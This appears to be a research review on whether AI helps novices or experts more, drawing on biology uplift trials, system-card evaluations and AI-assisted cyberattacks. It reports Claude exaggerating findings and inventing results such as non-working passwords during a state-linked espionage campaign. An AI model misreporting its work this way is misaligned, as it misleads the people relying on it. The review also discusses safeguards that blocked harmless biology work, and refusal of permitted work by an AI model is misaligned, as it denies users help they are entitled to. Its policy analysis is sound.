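A person who uses AI can do worse than the AI would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations.

Only 171 of the results included a measure of how well the AI did alone. In these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The same researchers had found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

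AI alone doesn't always beat a person with AI, and in some experiments the person alone did better than both. Results varied widely between experiments, and smaller experiments tended to report larger benefits. AI systems selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained much more from AI when it was better than they were at the task. This fits the idea that AI fills gaps, and it suggests that novices should usually gain more, since almost any AI is more likely to outperform a novice than an expert. They also found better results when people and AI did different parts of the work. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments that divided up the work may have differed in other ways.

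Under the verification model, users who accept every right answer from the AI do at least as well as the AI alone, because they can only add to what it gets right. The doctors who did worse with GPT-4 than GPT-4 did alone must therefore have rejected some of its right answers or never obtained them.

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. If the novice in the verification model rejects more than about 1% of its right answers, the result is worse than the AI's own. The expert can reject up to 42% of them and still improve the result, because the expert catches most mistakes and can often solve the problem independently. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even the expert has to accept at least 96% of its right answers to improve the result. As AI improves, both may do best to accept its answers unchanged, in which case the expert's skill adds nothing.

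### What the models leave out

In the verification model, the AI's mistakes are unrelated to how hard a problem is for people. If the AI and people tend to fail on the same problems, an expert's skill adds much less. Suppose the AI fails on the hardest 30% of problems and the expert on the hardest 20%. The expert can then correct the AI on at most 10% of all problems. With AI, the expert succeeds 79.5% of the time instead of 92.8%, slightly below the 80% the expert achieves alone. The novice, who can solve only the easiest 30%, still reaches 70% with AI. AI that fails on the same problems as people therefore narrows the gap more than in the original calculation. The effect would be the opposite if the AI failed on problems people find easy.

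Time may also affect who benefits more from AI. The experts in the data analysis experiment understood more but finished less, and they might have finished more too if they had had several days instead of 30 minutes. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model workers who spend the time AI saves on the tasks they still do themselves, and so do those tasks better. Whoever is best at the remaining tasks may benefit most from the extra hours.

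The models also treat skill as fixed, although using AI can change it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reviews a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool stopped paying attention, deferred to it and stopped improving. In the verification model's terms, a better AI raised a but lowered d. A novice who relies on AI for years may never learn to catch its mistakes, while one who studies its answers may come to need it less.

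The effect also depends on what people use AI for. The same review describes a study of design work in which AI made everyone more creative when they used it to come up with ideas. When they used it to carry out the design, it helped only the novices, and it slowed the experts down without making their work more creative.

Finally, the models describe one person making one attempt. Someone with a 2.8% chance of completing a ten-step project will probably fail, but if a hundred such people tried independently, about three would succeed on average.

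## What do biology trials show for novices and trained scientists?

AI has helped novices a lot on written and computer-based biology tasks, but it has not clearly helped more of them finish work in a laboratory. Trained scientists also write better plans with AI. Nobody seems to have published a randomized controlled trial of how much AI helps them in a laboratory, so it is unknown whether they or novices gain more there.

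Safety researchers and AI companies run most of these trials to find out whether AI could help someone do harm. The trials test some of the skills a harmful project would need, using exam questions, written plans or harmless laboratory tasks. Someone who does well has some of the necessary skills but may still be far from able to carry out an attack.

### Novices on written and computer tasks

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 people who reported little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Most did one longer computer task, for which the researchers randomly assigned AI access.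 The AI users could consult several leading models from mid-2025 and compare the answers.

In the study, novices with AI had an accuracy of a little over 17%, compared with about 5% for those with the internet alone. That is a gain of about 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times the accuracy. The study's best-known result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, exaggerates the difference because 4.16 is a ratio of odds.

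Strict marking may also have made the relative gain look larger. On three of the tests, participants got credit only if they picked out every true statement from a list. Someone guessing would get a list of four statements right about one time in 16. On a virology test of this kind, novices with only the internet scored 5.1%, which may be little better than guessing on the shorter lists. But novices with AI also came closer to the right answers when the researchers gave partial credit, so the benefit doesn't depend on the strict marking.

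Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They scored 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on a test about human pathogens, compared with 31.0%. The experts did better on the molecular biology test, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%.

These comparisons are less impressive than they sound. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the researchers meant the novices to have ample time. The written tests also relied on the group of ten novices. And because the experts had no AI, the results can't show how much it would have helped them, which could be more than it helped the novices.

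#### Why the AI did better alone

The best AI model working alone usually beat novices who were using AI. On the molecular biology test, it scored 49.2%, nearly twice the novices' score. Members of the public likewise got far less information out of medical chatbots than the chatbots could provide.

More than 80% of the AI users tried to check the AI's answers, but novices who deferred to it more tended to do better, which is expected when the AI is much more accurate than the user. The novices were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it.

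On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices scored 27.8% with AI, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. However, a few participants found some of the questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Some of the novices' advantage may have come from finding the questions rather than from working well with AI.

AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Everyone in this part of the study received the most relevant published paper, so AI could not help by finding it. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is hard to interpret.

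Refusals seem to have been uncommon, since about 90% of AI users gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards. Companies have tightened these safeguards since. Anthropic (2026), for example, released Claude Fable 5 with extra safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology. A novice using a public model today might therefore get less help than the participants did, even though the model is more capable.

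### Novices in the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial found no increase in the number of novices who completed its main tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) describes this trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in summer 2025 with 153 participants. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

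No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. But half came from the biological sciences, so many were new to laboratory work without being new to biology. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use both AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones and operate the equipment without help from staff. They could try each task as many times as they liked. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the lack of a clear benefit.

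| | Internet alone | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8%* |

*The difference fell just short of statistical significance.

AI users seemed to get further through the work even when they didn't finish it. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps had a higher completion rate in the AI group. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

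Progress through the early steps could matter outside the trial, where a determined person might have more than eight weeks. But someone who reaches the second-to-last step still fails if the project needs every step to work. The partial progress shows that AI was useful, but it doesn't show that more people would have finished with more time.

#### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few more or fewer successes could have changed the result. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead.

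The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting completions by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. At the upper end, AI would raise the completion rate among novices from 6.6% to about 17%, an increase many people would consider worrying.

When the researchers planned the trial, they expected many more participants to finish, assuming rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. Given the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

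The trial does provide evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the odds of completing the core tasks as much as it raised the odds of a correct answer in Zhang and colleagues' study, about 17 of the 77 AI users would have finished, but only four did. Both studies used models from about the same time, so the gap between written and laboratory results is probably real. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI may help novices much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

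Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At that rate, if 20% of novices complete a task without AI, about 28% would complete it with AI. The estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%.

This is the best single estimate of the laboratory benefit, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and a different model could give a somewhat different answer. The estimate is for a typical single task. For completing all three core tasks, the same model's estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

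In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory (Romero-Severson et al., 2025), novices with AI also did somewhat better on a laboratory task than novices without it. The pilot adds little evidence, however, because it had only ten participants and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Completing Active Site's core tasks did not show that participants could run a whole project. Someone working alone would also have to obtain a working laboratory and materials, which the trial supplied, and use the product of one task in the next, whereas participants did each task separately.

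### Why did the written gains not carry over?

One explanation is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, which people learn by watching and doing and find hard to put into words. A written answer can describe how healthy cells look, but a novice still has to recognise them under a microscope. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the procedures done.

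The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the novices managed it without AI, and AI seemed to help most with this task. The novices had much more trouble with a task that involved choosing the right materials from written information, which one might expect AI to be good at.

Bad advice from AI seems to have been part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a new analysis, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the RAND Corporation, of the trial's chat records and laboratory notebooks. The analysis looked closely at that choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer before starting the practical work.

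The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks show that 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and four used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the remaining 29 people, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

The success rate at the practical stage was therefore as high as 41%, not the 21% that the original figures implied. If the other 31 people had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed this task instead of 12. But the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. If so, better advice would have helped the others less than this estimate suggests.

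Novices had little chance of noticing these mistakes, while an expert with the same AI might have spotted them and asked again. The verification model predicts that AI will widen the gap between novices and experts in this situation, but the trial couldn't test this because it included no experts.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The mid-2025 models also handled badly written questions much worse. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit for novices, but we can only guess how large, because people don't always follow good advice and some of the failures happened during the lab work itself.

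AI users who exchanged more text with the AI or uploaded more images did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells, so more use would not necessarily have helped. As the trial went on, AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

#### Does a little biology training help?

Chan and colleagues suggested that some university biology helps people get more from AI. The Active Site trial is a rough test of this, because its participants differed in how much biology they already knew. On the cell-growing task, the effect of AI did not vary significantly with previous experience of biology, previous experience of AI, or scores on a reasoning test.

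This is weak evidence against the idea. Every participant was still a laboratory novice, and the researchers could compare these groups only on growing cells, because so few people succeeded at the other tasks. Participants could also easily get usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells from AI. Knowledge of biology might have mattered more on the task where the AI often gave wrong answers.

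### Trained scientists writing plans

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early OpenAI trial that compared 50 experts who had doctorates with 50 students who had some knowledge of biology. Some participants had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. Graders scored their written answers on a ten-point scale.

| Average gain with GPT-4 (points out of 10) | Experts | Students |
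|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The experts' estimated gains were larger on both measures, which would be skill amplification if they also started ahead. But none of the gains was statistically significant, and the difference between the two groups is even less certain. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

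#### A trial with Claude Mythos Preview

Newer evidence on trained scientists comes mostly from system cards, the documents in which AI companies describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult laboratory project based on published science. Twelve used Mythos Preview without its usual safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

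The reported average score was 64% of the available marks with Mythos Preview and 37% with the internet alone. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate of its size is rough because the comparison group was only six.

Although AI helped the biologists write better plans, none of the plans was complete. Graders checked each one for 18 possible critical failures, any of which would have made the project fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and the best plan had two, so even that one would not have worked. Anthropic also notes that even a perfect plan would be hard for an expert to carry out.

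The number of critical failures did not fall steadily as models improved. Biologists using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial with Claude Opus 4.5. Participants in the earlier trial could spread their 16 hours over four days rather than three. Each group also had only ten people, so differences of one or two failures between models may mean little.

Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write five plans by itself, with extra tools. These averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all scored at least as well as the typical biologist using the model, so the biologists' training seems to have added little on this task.

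The result is hard to interpret as evidence about experts in particular. If the AI wrote most of what earned marks, a novice who submitted its plan unchanged might have scored as well as the biologists. The trial had no novices, so it can't show whether training increased the benefit of AI or made little difference to it.

The participants were also only partly expert. They had doctorates in biology but no background in weapons or defence, and some may never have worked on this kind of project. They were more like IG Group's marketing specialists, who knew the field but not the task, than its web analysts.

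#### What specialists thought of the help

Anthropic also asked more than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, to try to develop harmful scenarios with Mythos Preview and rate its help from 0 to 4. The typical rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that only a few leading experts could offer.

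The specialists' scenarios were largely feasible. In a separate exercise, ten PhD-level biologists without the specialists' background used the same model, and graders judged none of their plans both heavily improved by AI and likely to succeed. The specialists' better results may reflect what they knew beforehand rather than greater help from AI, because they could already devise feasible scenarios without it, as Anthropic acknowledges.

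Several specialists said that the model helped most in areas where they knew least. This fits the idea that AI is especially useful to a skilled person who is weak at one step of a task. But one of them suggested that people are worse at noticing mistakes outside their own field, so the help there may only seem better. Ratings alone can't show which explanation is right, because the person who receives the help also judges its quality.

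Anthropic also expects Mythos Preview to help expert teams because of how well it does alone. On a computational design task, its average performance was in the top quarter of 57 specialists who did the same task. The trial of doctors with GPT-4 is a reason for caution, because a model that does well alone may add little for the people who consult it.

### Can AI make a generalist as good as a specialist?

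A small exercise in 2026 suggests that generalist biologists with AI can come close to specialists with AI. In its September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes five teams that had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Each team paired a PhD-level biologist with experts at using AI. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and the other three had a general microbiologist.

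The specialist teams scored only slightly higher than the generalist teams, and graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Specialists still noticed some technical problems the AI had missed, such as two proposed protections that could interfere with each other.

This looks like skill compression, but every team had AI, so nobody knows how far apart they would have been without it. AI may have closed most of a large gap between generalists and specialists, or the gap may have been small from the start because a 16-hour planning exercise gives specialists little chance to use their knowledge. Five teams are also too few to separate the effect of specialist training from individual ability.

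The AI experts may have helped these biologists as much as the model did, because they already knew how to question it. Novices in the other trials had to learn that for themselves. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That probably also reflects the time limit, since few people could learn a new field and write a full research plan in two working days.

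Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to attempt the kind of harmful design work it gives to outside experts. The fellows' plans were only marginally feasible and had large gaps, while the experts' scenarios were again largely feasible. The fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that produced useful answers.

Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge Mythos 5.1 caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. The model tended to present optimistic plans and correct them only when someone objected. This is evidence of how expertise helps, but Anthropic gives no error counts by skill level, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

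#### The newest models

The results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are similar. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the model's system card on a planning exercise about viruses that infect bacteria. A team of experts on these viruses wrote the highest-rated report, but graders have yet to give any report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Graders estimated that reports written with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, or about two working days, so the estimate implies a large time saving. However, nobody timed a comparable team without AI, and such estimates can be badly wrong, as the programmers' were in METR's first trial.

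Mythos 5.2 was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but it was still poor at identifying which technical details mattered and which ideas were new. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes lasting weaknesses that limit how far that model can substitute for scarce human expertise. If so, users must still supply some of the judgment, which should favour experts on open-ended projects. However, the system card gives the company's overall assessment, not the result of a trial comparing novices with experts.

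### The missing laboratory trial

The trials have tested novices on written tasks and in the laboratory, and trained scientists on written tasks. As of December 2026, no published randomized trial seems to have tested trained scientists in the laboratory.

| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | About 5% correct without AI, over 17% with it | 6.6% completed the core tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |
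| Trained scientists | 0.37 of the marks without AI, 0.64 with it | No trial found |

The written results for novices and scientists are not comparable either, because the tasks and models differed. The novices mostly answered test questions using models from 2025, while the scientists wrote long plans using a 2026 model and could earn marks for parts of a plan that would fail as a whole. The novices had the larger relative gain (about 3.5 times, compared with 1.7 times for the scientists), but the scientists had the larger absolute gain (27 points out of 100, compared with 12). Either comparison could reverse if both groups did the same task with the same model.

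*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes several new tests that OpenAI used for its latest model. One measures how well the model predicts the results of unpublished experiments, and another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project it can do alone. These tests do not fill the gap in the laboratory evidence, because they measure what the AI can do, and the novice trials have already shown that this poorly predicts what people achieve with it.

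Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which found that researchers used AI a lot but that it helped them less in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues, however, point to recent demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster. Neither the report nor the demonstrations provide a randomized comparison with scientists working without AI.

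It is hard to predict what such a trial would find. Trained scientists already have the practical skills that novices lacked, and they are more likely to notice when AI recommends the wrong materials, so they could turn good advice into finished work more often. But they may need little advice on familiar tasks, and AI would then save them some reading without reducing their hours at the bench.

The trial would also have to avoid a ceiling effect, since most experienced laboratory scientists might finish Active Site's tasks without AI. Completion time would be a better measure, as it was for novices: those who succeeded at growing cells did so about six days sooner with AI. A harmless project unfamiliar to both novices and scientists would be even better, because both could learn something from the AI. Some researchers expect AI to give dangerous abilities to trained people before novices,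 and such a trial would be the most direct way to look for early signs of this.

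## Who has gained more from AI in actual attacks?

People of all skill levels already use AI to break into computers and steal data, so cybercrime can provide evidence about real harm that biology trials can't. Until late 2025, AI seems to have helped skilled criminals more than beginners. In 2026, AI agents could do much more of an attack by themselves, which gives beginners more to gain. But nobody has measured how much either group gained in real attacks, because nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without AI.

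### What British officials expected

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) bases its assessments on classified intelligence as well as public research. In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted how much AI would help three groups of attackers over the next two years. Its ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

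| | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled criminals and hacktivists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malicious software | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
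| Spreading through a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Extracting stolen data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected AI to help the least skilled attackers more than other attackers at deceiving people. AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal an email as fraudulent, and professional teams already make fewer of those mistakes.

A beginner can improve a lot with AI and still be far behind an expert. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people fall for a beginner's scam emails and 50 in 1,000 fall for a state team's. If AI raises these numbers to 5 and 60, the beginner has become five times as effective, but the state team has gained 10 victims per 1,000 people, compared with the beginner's 4.

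The same assessment judged highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, which require money, good training data and experts in both AI and hacking. Some states, for example, may have enough malware to train a specialised model, while beginners have only publicly available models.

States may also gain more than beginners, who have no comparable operations to expand. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has kept states from carrying out sophisticated attacks at scale, and that AI agents will ease this shortage.

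The NCSC expected skilled criminals to build AI tools and sell them to beginners, so AI that at first helps only skilled criminals may later help beginners too.

The second assessment, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), kept the same ranking. It predicted that in the near term only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in advanced operations, while beginners would again improve from a low starting point. It described fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely by 2027 because skilled people would still have to take part.

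Both assessments are expert judgments rather than measurements, and AI has improved quickly since. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete alone. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an internal estimate from February 2026 that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have grown about 16-fold between May 2025 and December 2026. Two models released after the estimate was made exceeded the trend.

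### What criminals told each other

Discussions among criminals suggest that beginners gained little from AI before 2026. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 cybercrime forum discussions that mentioned AI or related terms between November 2022 and December 2025. They used software to sort the discussions by topic and read several thousand themselves.

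Most of the people who found AI useful already knew how to program. They used it for ordinary coding, often in legitimate jobs or hobby projects, much as they had once used search engines and question-and-answer sites. Several warned that someone who can't read code won't know which part has broken or how to ask AI to fix it.

Beginners showed a lot of interest in chatbots advertised as built for crime, but mostly asked for free access. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack or made working tools with these products. The apparent developers of one well-known product admitted that it was just a chatbot without restrictions.

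Beginners also had a good alternative, because the forums are full of ready-made criminal tools that need little skill to use. Even a chatbot that writes working code adds little for someone who can download a finished program. Safeguards on mainstream models also seem to have helped, since users complained from late 2024 that workarounds had become harder to find and soon stopped working.

Silence on a forum is weak evidence, though, because someone who makes money with AI has a reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that forum members gain status and customers by showing off methods that work, and that they did so in areas that AI had changed, such as manipulating search rankings. The study also leaves out states and organised crime, and its data end just as AI agents were becoming common.

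### A spy campaign and a lone hacktivist

AI companies can see some attacks in progress because the attackers are their customers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude and that the company believes worked for the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes a French-speaking hacktivist who worked alone, also using Claude.

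| | State-linked group, 2025 | Lone hacktivist, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies | European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers |
| Number of targets | About 30 | 42 |
| Confirmed breaches | A handful | At least 14 |

In the state-linked campaign, AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main stages. In one example, they spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing work that had taken Claude 1 to 4 hours.

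If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that didn't work. The group therefore had to check everything it reported, and skilled attackers should be better at that than beginners.

The hacktivist stole data including party donor and member records, and built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI giving a low-level hacktivist abilities once associated with states.

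The hacktivist broke into more organisations than the state-linked group, but this doesn't mean AI made them equally capable. A small political website is probably much easier to breach than a large technology company. Anthropic also doesn't establish how skilled the hacktivist was before using AI, so the hacktivist may have been an experienced programmer rather than a novice.

The September report draws a broad conclusion from cases like this: "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Its other cases support this only partly:

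- Suspected members of the criminal group ShinyHunters often didn't seem to understand the systems they had entered and left the details to AI. One of them stole data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company. But Anthropic also calls these criminals advanced, so they may have been more like professionals working outside their own field than beginners.
- A group in China targeted about 50 organisations and found previously unknown flaws in a major security product. Two members were undergraduates, but they were studying at a school of computer engineering, and one had worked as an intern at a security company.
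- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It used AI to run much of its operation and to rebuild its tools whenever security products detected them.

In these cases, AI let small groups, and sometimes one person, do work that would once have needed a larger team. The cases are weaker evidence that AI can replace skill, because most of the attackers probably had some. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were unusual, and says they are not typical misuse.

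### Does skill still predict danger?

A larger set of Anthropic's data suggests that an attacker's technical skill is now a poor predictor of how dangerous their use of AI is. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the attacker's intentions and skill, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible damage.

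Guru and colleagues took skill out of the score and found that skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. More people with low or moderate skill were using AI during live attacks, not just to prepare for them.

This would be expected if AI were making up for missing skill, but the score does not measure how much anyone gained. Someone who could have done the same damage without AI might still score high. Claude also judged each person's skill from their requests and their use of tools, so a beginner who used AI well might have looked skilled. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase in risk.

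### Tests on practice targets

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the best comparison of skill levels, a randomized controlled trial that the RAND Corporation ran for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Researchers gave 157 people three sets of security challenges, each following an attack from beginning to end. About half of the people could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

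On the easiest set, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with more technical knowledge. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, compared with 1.4 times for the technical group. But most of the estimates, including those for speed, could be due to chance.

Almost nobody in either group completed the two harder sets, even with AI, so those sets can't show which group gained more. The trial also focused on people below expert level, so it doesn't show how much AI would have helped professional hackers.

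Novices gained most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices basic knowledge, or the motivation to continue, rather than an equal boost at every step. The models' safeguards slowed people down, since half of those with AI had at least one request refused.

Newer AI surpassed these results a few months later. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

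If anyone can hand these challenges to an AI agent, skill should matter much less. Novices would gain more on the easiest set, but on the harder sets both groups would go from solving almost none of the challenges to solving almost all of them, so the gap between them would barely change.

The retest had no novice participants, though, and some people would still struggle to install the software. The practice targets also had no defenders. An expert may still know when to change course or stop if a defender notices the attack and responds.

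A hacking contest showed the opposite pattern from the trial. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports results from Hack The Box, a security training company, which compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams did much better with AI, while less-skilled teams did worse.

The contest was not a randomized experiment, so teams that used AI may have differed from the others in skill or effort. It took place before the RAND retest, and beginners may have struggled to direct the AI agents then available. The RAND participants had chatbots rather than agents, which may also explain some of the difference.

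### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to Fadilpašić's *FBI confirms it thinks North Korean hackers hit Binance* (2026). This record theft, attributed to a capable state group and involving an AI tool, might look like clear evidence that AI helps capable attackers most.

But according to Binance, the hackers used one of the company's own internal AI tools, along with fake job interviews (The Korea Herald, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool was the only new element and that no other step required an AI model.

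Segal's company sells a product for detecting suspicious behaviour on video calls, so he has an interest in how people understand the theft. The hackers may also have used AI in steps that didn't require it. Security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, as Constantin reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (2026).

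Even so, the theft is weak evidence of how much AI adds to what a state team can do, because the hackers might have stolen just as much without it. They began in June and spent months getting into position, which suggests they had patience and skill that a beginner would lack.

### Which attackers appear in the record

Companies are more likely to catch careless attackers than careful ones, so the known cases can misrepresent who uses AI in attacks. Suppose 1,000 beginners and 100 experts misuse a company's model, and the company catches half of the beginners but only a tenth of the experts. It will know of 500 beginners and 10 experts, so beginners will make up 98% of the known cases but only 91% of the attackers.

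Each company also sees only its own users. A state that runs a model on its own computers won't appear in any AI company's records, and neither will a criminal who downloads one. Hughes and colleagues found that forum users had turned to downloadable models as the safeguards on mainstream chatbots improved, although these models were usually less useful.

The cases that companies publish may be biased the other way, because investigators have more reason to write about a state's spies or an unusually capable criminal than about a beginner who gave up. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as major threats.

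It can also be hard to tell who is behind an attack. The hacktivist used stolen access to Claude, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. In its public report on the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic attributes the campaign to the Chinese state without giving its evidence. Anthropic warns that as more attackers use the same AI tools, it becomes harder to judge from an attack's sophistication whether a state or an individual carried it out.

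Aguirre and colleagues recommend a shared database that would link misuse of AI models to actual attacks. Researchers could use it to check whether attackers who use AI cause more damage than those who don't, and whether the difference varies with the attackers' skill. But attackers who choose to use AI may be more capable to begin with, so any extra damage they cause might not be due to AI.

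## Does hazardous uplift to amateurs or to capable actors add more risk?

If an attack takes only a few steps, AI probably adds more risk by helping amateurs, because there are so many of them. If it takes many steps, AI may add more risk by helping capable actors, such as trained scientists and state teams, who already have much of the necessary skill. Nobody knows the numbers well enough to say which applies to the worst attacks. Helping people with some scientific training may add more risk than helping either complete beginners or leading experts.

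### What carries over from the workplace

An attacker often lacks the conditions that helped weak workers gain from AI. The support workers at the American software company had a tool trained on similar chats, and customers told them quickly when a suggestion didn't work. Junior programmers had colleagues who reviewed their code. Most workers also used AI for tasks it didn't refuse.

A lone amateur planning a biological attack may have none of this. Asking a colleague for help risks arrest, and an experiment can fail weeks after the mistake that ruined it. Mainstream AI models also refuse some requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% because they stopped too much harmless work. The model still refuses dual-use work (work that could serve good or harmful ends) in fields such as virology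 and toxicology.

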